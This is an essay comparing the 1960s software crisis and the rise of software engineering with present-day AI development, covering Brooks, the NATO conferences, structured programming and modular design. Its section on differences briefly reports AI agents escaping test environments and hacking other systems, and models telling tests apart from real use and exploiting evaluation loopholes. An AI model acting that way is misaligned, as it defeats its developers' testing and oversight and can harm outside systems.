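# How software engineering responded to its crisis, and what AI developers can learn from it

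## What was the software crisis, and how bad was it?

The software crisis is the claim that, by the late 1960s, large software projects had become more ambitious than their developers could handle. Programs arrived late, cost more than planned and failed in use. The claim is associated with a conference that the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) sponsored at Garmisch, in southern Germany, in October 1968. The conference also popularized the name of the proposed cure, software engineering, which is the attempt to build and maintain software by systematic, teachable and measurable methods, as other engineers build their products. Software developers have tried one such method after another since then, and their record is an obvious precedent for the companies that now train general-purpose AI models. How useful this precedent is depends first on what went wrong in the 1960s and how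 widespread the problems were, and historians disagree about both.

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. An operating system is the program that shares out memory and processing time, handles disks and printers, and starts and stops other programs. A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions for the machine. Both are systems software, while applications, such as payroll programs, do the work the owner bought the machine for.

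Discussing whether software is good requires a few more terms. A requirement states what a system must achieve in the world. An air traffic control system, for example, must keep aircraft a safe distance apart. A specification states how a system or component must behave, precisely enough to check. It might require a warning to appear on the controller's screen within two seconds when two aircraft come closer than five miles. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the requirements and the specification are the right ones for the people affected. A warning that always appears within two seconds passes verification, even if it comes too late for a pilot to turn. This difficulty was familiar early on. In *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report of a second NATO conference, a participant named Oestreicher complains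 that however precisely people specify a system, once they have built it they find that it is not quite what anyone wanted.

### OS/360 and Brooks's law

Randell (2018) recalls in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that computer manufacturers of the period usually gave systems software away with the hardware. A customer who changed machines generally had to abandon or rewrite every application. IBM set out to end that with System/360, a line of computers on which the same program could run on any model. IBM puts the cost at $5 billion over four years for the whole line, including hardware.

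The operating system for the line, OS/360, became the standard example of software trouble. Frederick Brooks took over its development in 1964 and left IBM the following year. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) estimates that more than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, counting writers, machine operators and secretaries, and that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. The cost is less certain. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report of the Garmisch conference, quotes Edward David of Bell Labs as saying, on the word of IBM's head, T. J. Watson, that OS/360 cost over $50 million a year during its preparation. An early version, from the first quarter of 1966, already had 1,043 modules and almost 400,000 statements.

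Brooks conceded that OS/360 was late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform very well until several releases after the first. He blamed most of its flaws on the period when he was in charge of the design. He thought that by 1974 it had become quite reliable and very versatile, and customers used it widely. OS/360 was a very expensive success, although it appears in some lists of failures.

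Brooks wanted to explain why the software had been so much harder to manage than the hardware. Part of his answer was that managers estimated work in man-months, which treat twelve people working for one month as equal to one person working for twelve. The two cost the same, but they produce the same progress only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. New people on a software project need training and have to coordinate with the others. If each of n workers must coordinate separately with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who must coordinate, which means three pairs for three workers, 45 for ten, and 1,225 for fifty.

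Brooks works through a small case. Three people plan to finish a 12 man-month job in four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone a month late. If the estimate was wrong only for that first stage, nine man-months of work remain, with two months to do it. That requires four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three experienced people now spends a month training the newcomers. By the end of the third month, the other two have done two man-months of work, leaving seven. The true figure is higher, because the team has had to divide the job five ways instead of three, losing some finished work and lengthening the final tests. Five people cannot do all that in the remaining month. The product is about as late as if the manager had added nobody, and the manager is then tempted to add more people. (If the whole estimate was too low, 18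 man-months remain and the manager needs nine people, which makes matters worse.) "Oversimplifying outrageously", Brooks summarizes this as Brooks's law: adding manpower to a late software project makes it later.

The case is arithmetic on assumed numbers, and OS/360 is a single project examined afterwards by its own manager, so neither can be used to establish how often the law holds. The law is persuasive because its mechanism requires only that newcomers take up the time of people who already know the work. Brooks also found that few conventionally scheduled projects set aside half their time for testing, although most ended up spending that much. Many therefore seemed on schedule until the final tests, when the delivery date was close and the temptation to hire was strongest.

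He didn't think small teams were the solution either. Ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, would still have needed ten years to write OS/360, even if easier communication had made them another seven times as productive.

### Garmisch and Rome

In early 1967, NATO's Science Committee began looking for something useful to do in computer science. That autumn it set up a study group, which settled on software and recommended a working conference. The group chose the title "software engineering" to be provocative. The title implied that software development needed theoretical foundations and practical disciplines like those of the older branches of engineering, and did not yet have them. Brian Randell, then at IBM, edited the conference report with the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Randell thinks the title came from the conference's chairman, Friedrich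 Bauer, and says it described "a requirement rather than a reality".

More than fifty people from eleven countries attended, from universities, computer manufacturers and software firms. They broadly agreed that software production was primitive compared with other engineering, but disagreed about how much that mattered. J. N. Buxton of the University of Warwick said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well and that the worry concerned a "sensitive edge" of systems on which society depended. R. C. Hastings of IBM, who worked with fourteen large installations running OS/360, found users reasonably satisfied and objected to the gloom. Ken Kolence, co-founder of a small software company, disliked the word "crisis" because, he said, only large systems were in difficulty, not payroll or sorting programs. Douglas Ross of MIT answered that a man having a heart attack is in a crisis even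 if his arms and legs are fine. Alan Perlis, one of the most senior computer scientists present, wondered whether bad software was that important to society. Randell asked whether even the good systems were good enough for someone's life to depend on them from one second to the next.

They also disagreed about remedies. Naur and Randell record Buxton's warning that more than twenty programmers on one project is usually disastrous, and Perlis's reply that the subject would die unless people learned to organise hundreds or thousands. Robert McClure thought the situation was no different from that in any research and development shop. He blamed the industry for refusing to re-engineer last year's model, and suspected that sales offices were promising what programmers could not deliver.

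The most specific diagnosis came from David and from Alexander Fraser of Cambridge University. They described a widening "software gap" between ambitions and achievements, which showed in broken promises to users and in costs that exceeded estimates. They argued that the root cause was compressing research, development and production into a single project. A manufacturer would normally find out whether an idea works, then develop a design, then go into production. Computer companies were selling systems with a delivery date while their programmers were still finding out whether the systems could work at all. Hollis Kinslow gave an example from IBM, his former employer. When IBM committed to delivering TSS/360, an operating system that let many users share one computer, within eighteen months, the plan relied on hardware that MIT had proposed but did not yet have running, and on other hardware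 in IBM's own laboratory that did not quite work.

David supported the argument with rough numbers. He said that estimates for software similar to something already built were in many cases accurate to within 10 to 30 percent, while estimates for work involving new software concepts were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4. McClure showed a chart of three Fortran compilers by the same group, whose estimates grew more reliable as its members gained experience. David's ranges are limited evidence because he gave them as a summary of experience, without the projects behind them. But if incompetence had been the main problem, familiar jobs should have gone badly wrong too, and by this testimony they mostly did not.

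The diagnosis was hard to act on. François Genuys of IBM France pointed out that nobody can always tell beforehand which jobs involve research. Buxton added that salesmen, under strong pressure from buyers and competitors, disguised research as ordinary production work when they sold it to customers. Ascher Opler of IBM proposed that manufacturers either say nothing until the product works, or announce which parts are uncertain and promise delivery in four or five years. Either option would have required a manufacturer to give up sales to a less scrupulous rival. David and Fraser also listed other causes, including weak management and unqualified programmers. Fraser's experience was with small projects, and he told the meeting that he did not know about large designs.

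A follow-up conference near Rome in October 1969 was meant to focus on techniques. Buxton and Randell, who edited its report, thought its most important outcome was the discovery of a "communication gap" between theorists and the practitioners running large projects. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, said that the practitioners felt like monkeys on show to the theorists, while the theorists felt that nobody let them speak. He told the practitioners that their basic programming techniques were out of date, and the academics that they had been disgracefully arrogant in refusing for years to take commercial data processing seriously. He also said that some of the large projects described at the meeting had been astonishingly successful. David complained of a profound lack of hard data. He said that the same technique succeeded in one place and failed in another, and that nobody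 had identified the factors that made the difference. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist with a low opinion of industrial programming, said that everyone wanted better techniques "because there is a crisis" but also wanted to keep their thinking habits, tools, hardware, tasks and organisations exactly as they were.

The organisers had hoped that NATO would fund an International Software Engineering Institute, but open scepticism at the sessions ended that hope. *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (Randell, 1996) reprints a satire that Tom Simpson of IBM wrote for the occasion. In it, an institute for "Masterpiece Engineering" measures painters by brush strokes per day and promotes a promising student, L. da Vinci, to a management post buying paint and canvas. The organisers kept the satire out of the official report. Randell came away so disillusioned that he refused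 to use the term "software engineering" for about ten years.

### Who declared the crisis?

Later histories tend to simplify all this into a story in which the whole computing world met at Garmisch, found that its projects were all failing and declared a software crisis. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010) that the phrase "software crisis" occurs once in the 1968 report, in a linking remark by the editors about what "some members" chose to call the problem. "Software gap" occurs four times, always in extracts from David and Fraser. The 1969 report also has "software crisis" once, again from the editors, and Randell has told Haigh that he probably drafted that passage.

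The word count is only suggestive, because Naur and Randell transcribed only the stretches of tape that interested them. Randell also describes how they joined quotations from separate sessions into "pseudo-verbatim" discussions. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs, who was there, called the result "a triumph of misapplied quotation". Participants' memories also conflict with the report. In a 2001 interview that Haigh quotes, Kolence recalled Perlis insisting at Garmisch that only teams of six or eight could build software, but the printed report has Perlis saying the opposite. We probably can't find out how often people said "crisis" aloud that week.

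Haigh's evidence about who attended is stronger. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) counts 24 people at Garmisch from universities, ten from corporate research laboratories, ten from other parts of computer manufacturers and only five from software and service firms. Of the 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to Algol, an international programming language for scientific work, or to languages that drew on it. The leading figures included a faction that was then losing a fight over Algol's next version. Banks, insurers and manufacturing companies, where most of the world's programmers worked, sent nobody. Brooks and the others who had led the work on OS/360 were also absent, although the participants discussed it more than any other system. "Software" in 1968 still mostly meant systems software. On this reading, the crisis concerned operating systems and compilers, as seen by researchers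 who had built small and elegant ones.

That fits what the participants had worked on better than what they feared. They talked about air traffic control and putting all of a hospital's applications on a computer. John Harr of Bell Labs described a telephone exchange whose requirements allowed two hours out of service in 40 years. Even so, given the absences Haigh lists, Garmisch can't be treated as a survey of the state of programming.

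Haigh finds little use of the phrase "software crisis" before 1972, when Dijkstra used it four times in "The Humble Programmer", his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Dijkstra exaggerated when he told his audience that talk of such a crisis had been blasphemy until Garmisch, where he said it was first openly admitted. In 1961 the computing commentator Herb Grosch was listing late and failed programs by name, and by the end of the 1960s trade writers had announced crises in information, management and machine accounting.

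Dijkstra believed that programming was a branch of mathematics and beyond the ability of most people then paid to do it, and he hoped that a small corps of better-trained people would in time replace them. His own Algol compiler had taken eight months and less than three person-years, while IBM's compiler for Fortran, a rival language, was rumoured to have taken 300 person-years. With that experience behind him, he blamed the troubles of OS/360 on big teams of mediocre programmers, and his remedy was structured programming (building programs from a few simple, orderly patterns) and mathematical proof. Others saw self-interest in the talk of a crisis. Albert Endres of IBM, who had been at Garmisch, later said that theorists had exaggerated the crisis to justify their work, and the historian Hellige (2006) likewise links a "greatly exaggerated" account of it to the organisers' offer of recipes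 for solving it.

The historians Haigh criticises saw more than the short version of the story suggests. Michael Mahoney, who brought the crisis into the history of computing in 1988, knew that "software" then meant systems software, and he showed how much the early talk of engineering relied on borrowed images such as the assembly line and interchangeable parts. Donald MacKenzie followed the history from Garmisch to mathematical proof and safety-critical systems, and looked more closely than anyone before Haigh at what each participant wanted. Nathan Ensmenger studied commercial programming and found a labour crisis there by the early 1960s, with managers trying to get control of the work. Haigh objects that Ensmenger treats Garmisch as a turning point for people who were not invited to it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine Ensmenger's main finding that businesses had trouble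 with programming well before 1968, which Haigh's own collection of earlier complaints also supports.

### The failure figures

None of this shows how often large projects failed. David had said at Rome that no such data existed, and the two statistics that writers quoted most often in later decades do not provide any. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, published a study of a handful of software contracts that were already in trouble. Very little of the money had bought programs that agencies could use as delivered. The study shows how badly such contracts can end, but it cannot give a failure rate for government software, let alone for software in general.

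The other statistic comes from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. The report classed only a small minority of computing projects as successes. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold found that its average cost overrun was far higher than those in other surveys, and questioned how Standish had picked its cases. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef criticized Standish's definition of success. A project succeeded if it met its original forecasts of time, cost and functions, so the figure measures forecasting. A company that pads its estimates will do well by that standard even if nobody likes its software. OS/360 would do badly, even though it ran for years on a great many machines.

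Without a sound failure rate, the evidence for a crisis consists of particular systems and the testimony of people who built them. That evidence shows a serious and recurring problem with large projects that were made for one customer or one machine and contained something nobody had done before. "Crisis" suggests a more general breakdown than this evidence can establish, as several participants at Garmisch said at the time. The word also implies a turning point, but the same kind of project kept failing in the same way afterwards, while much other software improved enormously.

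Randell himself distinguishes software packages from large one-off systems. Packages, sold to thousands or millions of customers, hardly existed in 1968. Their makers usually start with something simple and improve it under competition, with customers serving as unpaid testers, and the best packages far surpass anything that worried the people at Garmisch. Developers of large one-off systems still tend to attempt the full design from the start. Randell's example is the National Programme for IT in England's health service, which planned one set of online services for 50 million patients, more than 300 hospitals and 350,000 nurses. In 2006, he and a group of other professors asked for an independent review of the programme. Its managers agreed that a review could be valuable, but senior officials then ruled it out. In 2011 the government in effect disbanded the programme, which had met very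 few of its goals. By Randell's account, the government had by then admitted to a total cost of more than £20 billion.

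## How far does the position of AI developers resemble it?

By Randell's distinction, the AI models of 2026 resemble software packages in some ways and OS/360 in others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Like the buyers of packages, these people also serve as testers, and OpenAI has described a way of searching their conversations for failures that appear only in real use. A new model is closer to OS/360 in that it is a large, expensive project containing something nobody has done before, and a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. These developers do not write a model as IBM's programmers wrote OS/360, so how much of software's history applies to them depends on how they make one.

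### How a model is made

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. In the first stage, initial training, ordinary computer code feeds the model text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The code then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. After initial training, the model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

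Developers turn the model into a product through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and then on its own attempts. In this second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same task, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating is called a reward. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Developers also run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do, and decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. After release, they can add standing instructions to the model's input, block some requests, or train a new version.

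A programmer fixes a payroll program that overpays overtime by finding the lines that calculate overtime and changing them. A model has no such lines, so its developer changes the training examples or the rewards and trains it again, which may change other behaviour as well.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The source became clearer a few months later, with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and it accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, a reward it had designed to encourage this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

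That didn't explain the goblins in other answers. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Developers also reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. In its coding tool, Codex, the company had to use a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. Much of this was ordinary debugging, in which people noticed a symptom and traced it to a cause. But the search took months, and the cause was a scoring rule for playful style that nobody had connected with goblins.

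### From craft to engineering

In her 1990 paper *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what software engineering would need to deserve its name. She based her answer on how older branches of engineering developed. Skilled people first practise a craft. As demand grows, the craft becomes commercial production, which requires management and repeatable procedures. Problems in production then lead people to develop a science, and practitioners become engineers when they can base their designs on it.

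Shaw's *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, a later set of slides, applies this to bridges. Roman builders learned from failure and repair, and did not use mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape. Later builders used rules of thumb about proportions to build longer, lighter spans, and began to use iron. Finding the right concepts, such as force, was the hardest part of developing a theory, but good theories of forces and the strength of materials existed by about 1700. Tables of the properties of materials followed around 1750, formal analysis of a whole bridge around 1850, and a systematic theory only around 1950. An iron railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed in 1847, while this theory was still developing. Engineering, in Shaw's phrase, lets ordinary people do what "formerly required virtuosos". Pennsylvania's transport department, for example, now requires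 designers of simple bridges to use its software, which handles spans of 18 to 200 feet.

Shaw places the software of 1968 at the craft stage. Methods of organising production followed between the 1970s and the 1990s, and some science grew out of commercial problems. For example, the difficulty of programs that do many things at once led to new logics for reasoning about them. She hesitates to call the whole field engineering because the word implies a level of assurance that protects the public, and her slides list failures such as the software update that destroyed Hitomi, an X-ray satellite. Hoda (2025) calls software engineering an established discipline in *Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code*, and credits its process models, tools and shared vocabulary. A field can have all of those and still produce unsafe systems, so Shaw's standard is more useful where software can hurt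 people.

On Shaw's scale, AI development has reached commercial production with little of the science. In engineering, as she describes it, analysing a design predicts the properties of the finished product. AI developers can do this to a limited extent. They can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they cannot work out from this whether the model will give dangerous medical advice or develop odd habits, such as talking about goblins. They resemble the bridge builders of the 1840s, who had a powerful new material and customers wanting longer spans but could not yet reliably calculate which designs would stand.

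### Technical debt and alchemy

People who worked on machine learning (training programs on data) were making similar comparisons before ChatGPT existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) drew on experience at Google. Technical debt is a metaphor for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. Programmers normally keep a large system manageable by dividing it into parts with strict boundaries, so that they can change one without disturbing the others. But a trained model mixes all its inputs together, so a change in one may alter the weight of the rest, a problem the paper calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

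They gave the example of a company that renumbers its products but leaves both the old and new numbers in the data. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the predictions go wrong. Sculley and colleagues also warned that deadlines could push a prototype into service as a finished product, and traced some of the untidy code around models to the separation of researchers from engineers. They reported their experience without measurements, and the systems they knew made narrower predictions than a chatbot does, but the goblins spread through the kind of entanglement they had described.

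The best-known quarrel began in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for earlier work with Benjamin Recht, told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks (the type of model that now dominates AI), found this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done harm, because it had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. Neural networks had worked well in practice, but nobody could guarantee that their training would settle on a good solution.

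Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could use to explain their methods to one another and to newcomers. He did not think more mathematics for its own sake would help. Rahimi and Recht's *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) adds that they had meant "alchemy" to describe a method that gets practical results, and that they did not want to slow invention. They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, and objected to experiments whose only purpose was to beat a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

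Rahimi and Recht also withdrew part of their evidence. One of their examples of fragile training involved a small change in how a computer rounded numbers. A colleague discovered that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero, so the failure was an ordinary software bug. They stood by two other cases, in which changing the order in which the computer added numbers could lead to a very different training result.

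LeCun's history is consistent with Shaw's, in which science often grows out of practice. It is a weaker reply to Rahimi and Recht, who were asking mainly for better experiments, which did not require a theory. Bridge builders learned a good deal from bridges that fell down, and LeCun's history does not settle how much risk the public should bear while the science develops.

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that people were building large systems out of data, machines and human decisions much as they had built bridges before civil engineering existed. He called for a new engineering discipline. His example was an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. White spots near the heart of the fetus suggested a raised risk of Down syndrome, but the statistics came from a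 study that had used a lower-resolution machine. Jordan suspected that the spots were noise from the newer machine's extra pixels. The combination could have misled a doctor even if the scanner and the study were each sound.

### Sufficient correctness

Shaw's keynote to a software engineering conference in July 2026, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), addressed software engineers who use AI, but much of it applies to the companies that make it. Software engineers have traditionally hoped to establish by reasoning that a program is correct, even when they settled for less. The output of generative AI is a sophisticated statistical prediction, so any assurance about it can only be probabilistic.

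Her other concern is unwritten knowledge, which leaves only a faint "digital shadow" in the text that models learn from. She recalls visiting a chemical company that had moved its operators into a central control room with data from all over the plant. This gave the company less control than it had expected, because experienced operators were used to noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around.

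Another of her examples, from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, concerns a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the settings in the software, including those of the valves. When a fault occurred just after a valve had opened to let in more catalyst, the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated. Leveson published the example in 1986, so AI did not create this problem. Shaw worries that people who go straight from a request in plain English to a running program skip the step at which someone might have caught the misunderstanding.

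Shaw asks for "sufficient correctness". For each use of a system, its designers should decide which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, then choose the most cost-effective checks. The required confidence depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice trouble and step in. It should rise when people start using a successful product for more serious work with less supervision. To choose checks well, engineers would need a catalogue comparing their cost, coverage and rigour, which Shaw says the field still lacks. David made much the same complaint at Rome in 1969.

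Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, uses arithmetic to show why the stakes and length of a task both matter. A system that succeeds 94 percent of the time may be acceptable in one setting and useless in another. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can fail at any step. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. With p at 0.95 and 20 steps, that is about 36 percent. To finish 95 percent of such tasks, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time. Real agents can do better than the formula predicts if they notice and correct their mistakes, or worse if an early mistake causes later steps to fail.

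Shaw's rule is harder for AI developers to follow than for the software engineers she addressed. A general-purpose model may write a birthday message for one customer and alter hospital records for another. Its developer must limit what people use it for, make it good enough for the most dangerous permitted use, or let customers, who know much less about the model, decide whether it is good enough for their purposes.

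### What is the same

David and Fraser's diagnosis at Garmisch, that companies were compressing research, development and production into one project, also describes AI development well. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models. That was more cautious than ignoring the tests, but the companies were still selling a product before they had established what it could do.

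Demand for AI has also grown faster than the methods for developing it. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. If a developer waits until it understands its model, a rival can sell sooner. The manufacturers whom Opler advised to say nothing until the product worked had the same problem. When models follow one another quickly, a fault can also pass into the next model before anyone has found the cause, as OpenAI's difficulty in stopping the goblins before GPT-5.5 shows.

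The symptoms are different, though. Large software in the 1960s arrived late, cost too much and often failed to do its job. AI models have arrived quickly and do enough of what people want to attract hundreds of millions of users, and the trouble comes mostly from the other things they do. Brooks's law and better cost estimates are therefore less useful to AI developers than the methods developed for safety-critical software.

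### What is different

Five differences bear on whether a method that worked for software can work for AI.

Developers produce a model's behaviour by training the model, not by writing instructions for it. Methods that depend on reading a program, or on building it from orderly parts, still suit the ordinary code around a model. To work on the model itself, these methods need some substitute for readable instructions.

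No full specification of a model's behaviour exists. Sculley and colleagues observed that people use machine learning precisely where they cannot express the behaviour they want as program logic. Developers do publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but nobody can turn "helpful" into a rule that determines the right response in every conversation. Specifications of ordinary software are incomplete too, as Shaw stresses, but much less so. A payroll program, for example, has a right answer for nearly every payslip. Checking a model against a specification can cover only the behaviour that someone can state precisely. This is one reason people dispute whether AI developers could copy the engineering behind flight software.

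An AI system can act on its own, and it may behave differently when tested. An agent can choose a sequence of actions that its developer never considered, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Ordinary software can also behave differently under test, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars during emissions tests, but engineers had written the code that detected those tests, whereas a good result from an AI system may mislead even its developer.

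A few firms dominate the development of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, a rough guide to the size of the field that omits any company that published nothing. Programmers at thousands of banks, insurers and manufacturers had to be persuaded to use better programming methods, whereas a rule for the most capable AI models has to reach perhaps a dozen companies. But those companies have more power to resist it, and a fault in one popular model can affect a great many people at once. Conventional software carries the same risk where many customers depend on one supplier. Shaw cites the faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

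AI capabilities change within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR, an independent evaluator, has also found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. Shaw's slides cite a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle, who found that ideas in software technology took 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to widespread use. A safety method that took as long to mature would have to work on models very unlike those its inventors had studied.

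## Did better programming methods make software better?

The debate over structured programming, Dijkstra's remedy for the crisis, was settled in far less than Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years. Dijkstra set out the method in 1969, and Harlan Mills, who promoted it at IBM, recalls in his retrospective *Structured Programming* (1986) that public opposition had disappeared by the mid-1970s. Evidence that it worked came more slowly, and there was less of it than the method's reputation suggests. Two less celebrated ideas, inspecting code in a group and using languages that rule out certain errors, have stronger quantitative evidence.

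### Structured programming

Programmers of the 1960s relied on the "go to" statement, which makes the computer jump to any other line of the program. In a payroll program, one line might jump ahead to the overtime calculation, which jumps back to the line that prints the payslip, which jumps to the start for the next employee. Someone reading the printing line cannot tell from it how the computer got there, or whether it has worked out the pay yet. Structured programming replaces free jumps with three patterns: a sequence of steps, a choice between alternatives, and a loop that repeats. The same program then looks like this:

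```
for each employee:
    read hours and rate
    if hours > 40:
        pay = 40 × rate + (hours − 40) × 1.5 × rate
    otherwise:
        pay = hours × rate
    print payslip
```

The loop contains a sequence, which contains a choice. The computer enters each part at the top and leaves it at the bottom, so a reader can check the overtime rule without following jumps through the rest of the program.

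Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had already proved that the three patterns can express the logic of any program that a flowchart can, so even complex problems did not need jumps, although many programmers thought they did. Mills thought the proof was especially valuable to managers, because a programmer could no longer claim that a problem was too difficult for the method.

The first well-known success was an archive system that IBM delivered to the New York Times in mid-1971, with about 85,000 lines of code and more than a hundred terminals. Mills reports that an internal IBM study put the team's productivity at five times that of similar projects. The system crashed once in its first year, at a time when such systems typically crashed several times a day. About a third of the 25 changes IBM made that year corrected definite errors, or roughly one for every 10,000 lines of code.

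This was a poor test of structured programming, though, because the team adopted several other new practices at the same time. A senior "chief programmer" led a small group, which grew from four people to eleven. They worked from the top level of the design downwards, kept the code in a library where everyone could see it, and read one another's work. The programmers' skill may also have mattered. Brooks supposed a sevenfold gap between excellent and mediocre programmers, which could explain a fivefold gain without any new method. Later adopters also found it hard to tell what had helped them. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1977) presented structured programming as one of nine related techniques and referred readers to IBM's manuals for the details.

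Mills has better evidence from NASA. For both the Apollo moon flights and the Skylab space station, IBM wrote one large system to control the mission and another to simulate it for training, with about 400 programmers on each project. Only the Skylab simulator used top-down structured programming. Productivity on the Skylab mission system was about the same as for Apollo, but on the simulator it tripled, even though the simulator was about twice the size of Apollo's. IBM developed the two Skylab systems at the same time, so a general improvement in its computers or management cannot explain the difference. A better team could explain it, however, and Mills was one of the method's main advocates.

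Controlled experiments might have separated these effects, but researchers ran few. Love (1977), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Program Structure on Program Understanding*, complained that people did not even agree on what structured programming was. Reiter (1978), in *Investigating Software Development Approaches*, describes an experiment at the University of Maryland in which students wrote a small compiler of about 1,200 lines. Six students working alone and six teams of three used whatever approach they liked. Seven more teams of three followed a disciplined method that combined structured programming with chief programmers, code reading and top-down design. The disciplined teams did better on nine out of ten measures of the process, such as how many computer runs they needed. On 96 of 127 measures of the finished programs, the three groups did not differ appreciably,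 and some of the differences that did appear had more than a 20 percent chance of being accidental. All the students wrote in a language designed for structured programming, so the experiment could show little about the harm done by jumps.

Vessey and Weber reviewed the existing studies in *Research on Structured Programming* (1984) and judged the evidence weak. Ten years later, Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass used this review in *Science and Substance* (1994) to support a wider complaint that software researchers tended to work out the benefits of a new method by argument and then recommend it to industry without testing it.

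The method may have worked even though the evidence for it is weak. It is now almost impossible to test because language designers built the three patterns into their languages, and some, including the designer of Python, left out "go to".

### Information hiding

Structured programming tidies the inside of a small piece of code. David Parnas of Carnegie Mellon University asked how to divide a large system into parts, called modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses the example of a program that makes an index of titles. The program produces every rotation of the words in each title, so "Rivers of France" also appears as "of France Rivers" and "France Rivers of". It then sorts all the rotations alphabetically, so that a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

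The obvious design has one module each to read, rotate, sort and print the titles, and a fifth to run the other four in order. They all work directly on shared tables in memory, so every programmer has to know how those tables are laid out. In Parnas's alternative, a separate module stores the titles. The others can reach them only through a few fixed requests, such as one for the third letter of the second word in line five, so their programmers needn't know how the letters are stored. Under this principle, which Parnas called information hiding, each module conceals a design decision that somebody may later want to change. He then examined which modules a programmer would have to alter for each of five such changes.

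| Change | Modules to alter in the first design | Modules to alter in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack the letters differently | All | Line storage |
| Store the rotations themselves, not pointers to them | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sort entries as needed, not all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

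The two designs could produce the same running program. They differ in how much a person must understand before changing it, and in how much the programmers must agree on before they can start working separately.

Parnas measured none of this. The index was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and he had tried the second design only in undergraduate projects. He said his view that the second design was easier to understand was subjective, and admitted that it would run more slowly unless special tools removed the overhead of the extra calls between modules. Anyone can see how far each change spreads through this program by counting the modules it affects. It is much harder to know how often developers correctly guess which decisions will change. Parnas himself guessed wrong when he fixed the order in which the rotations came, which needlessly ruled out a version that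 produced them already sorted.

### Inspections

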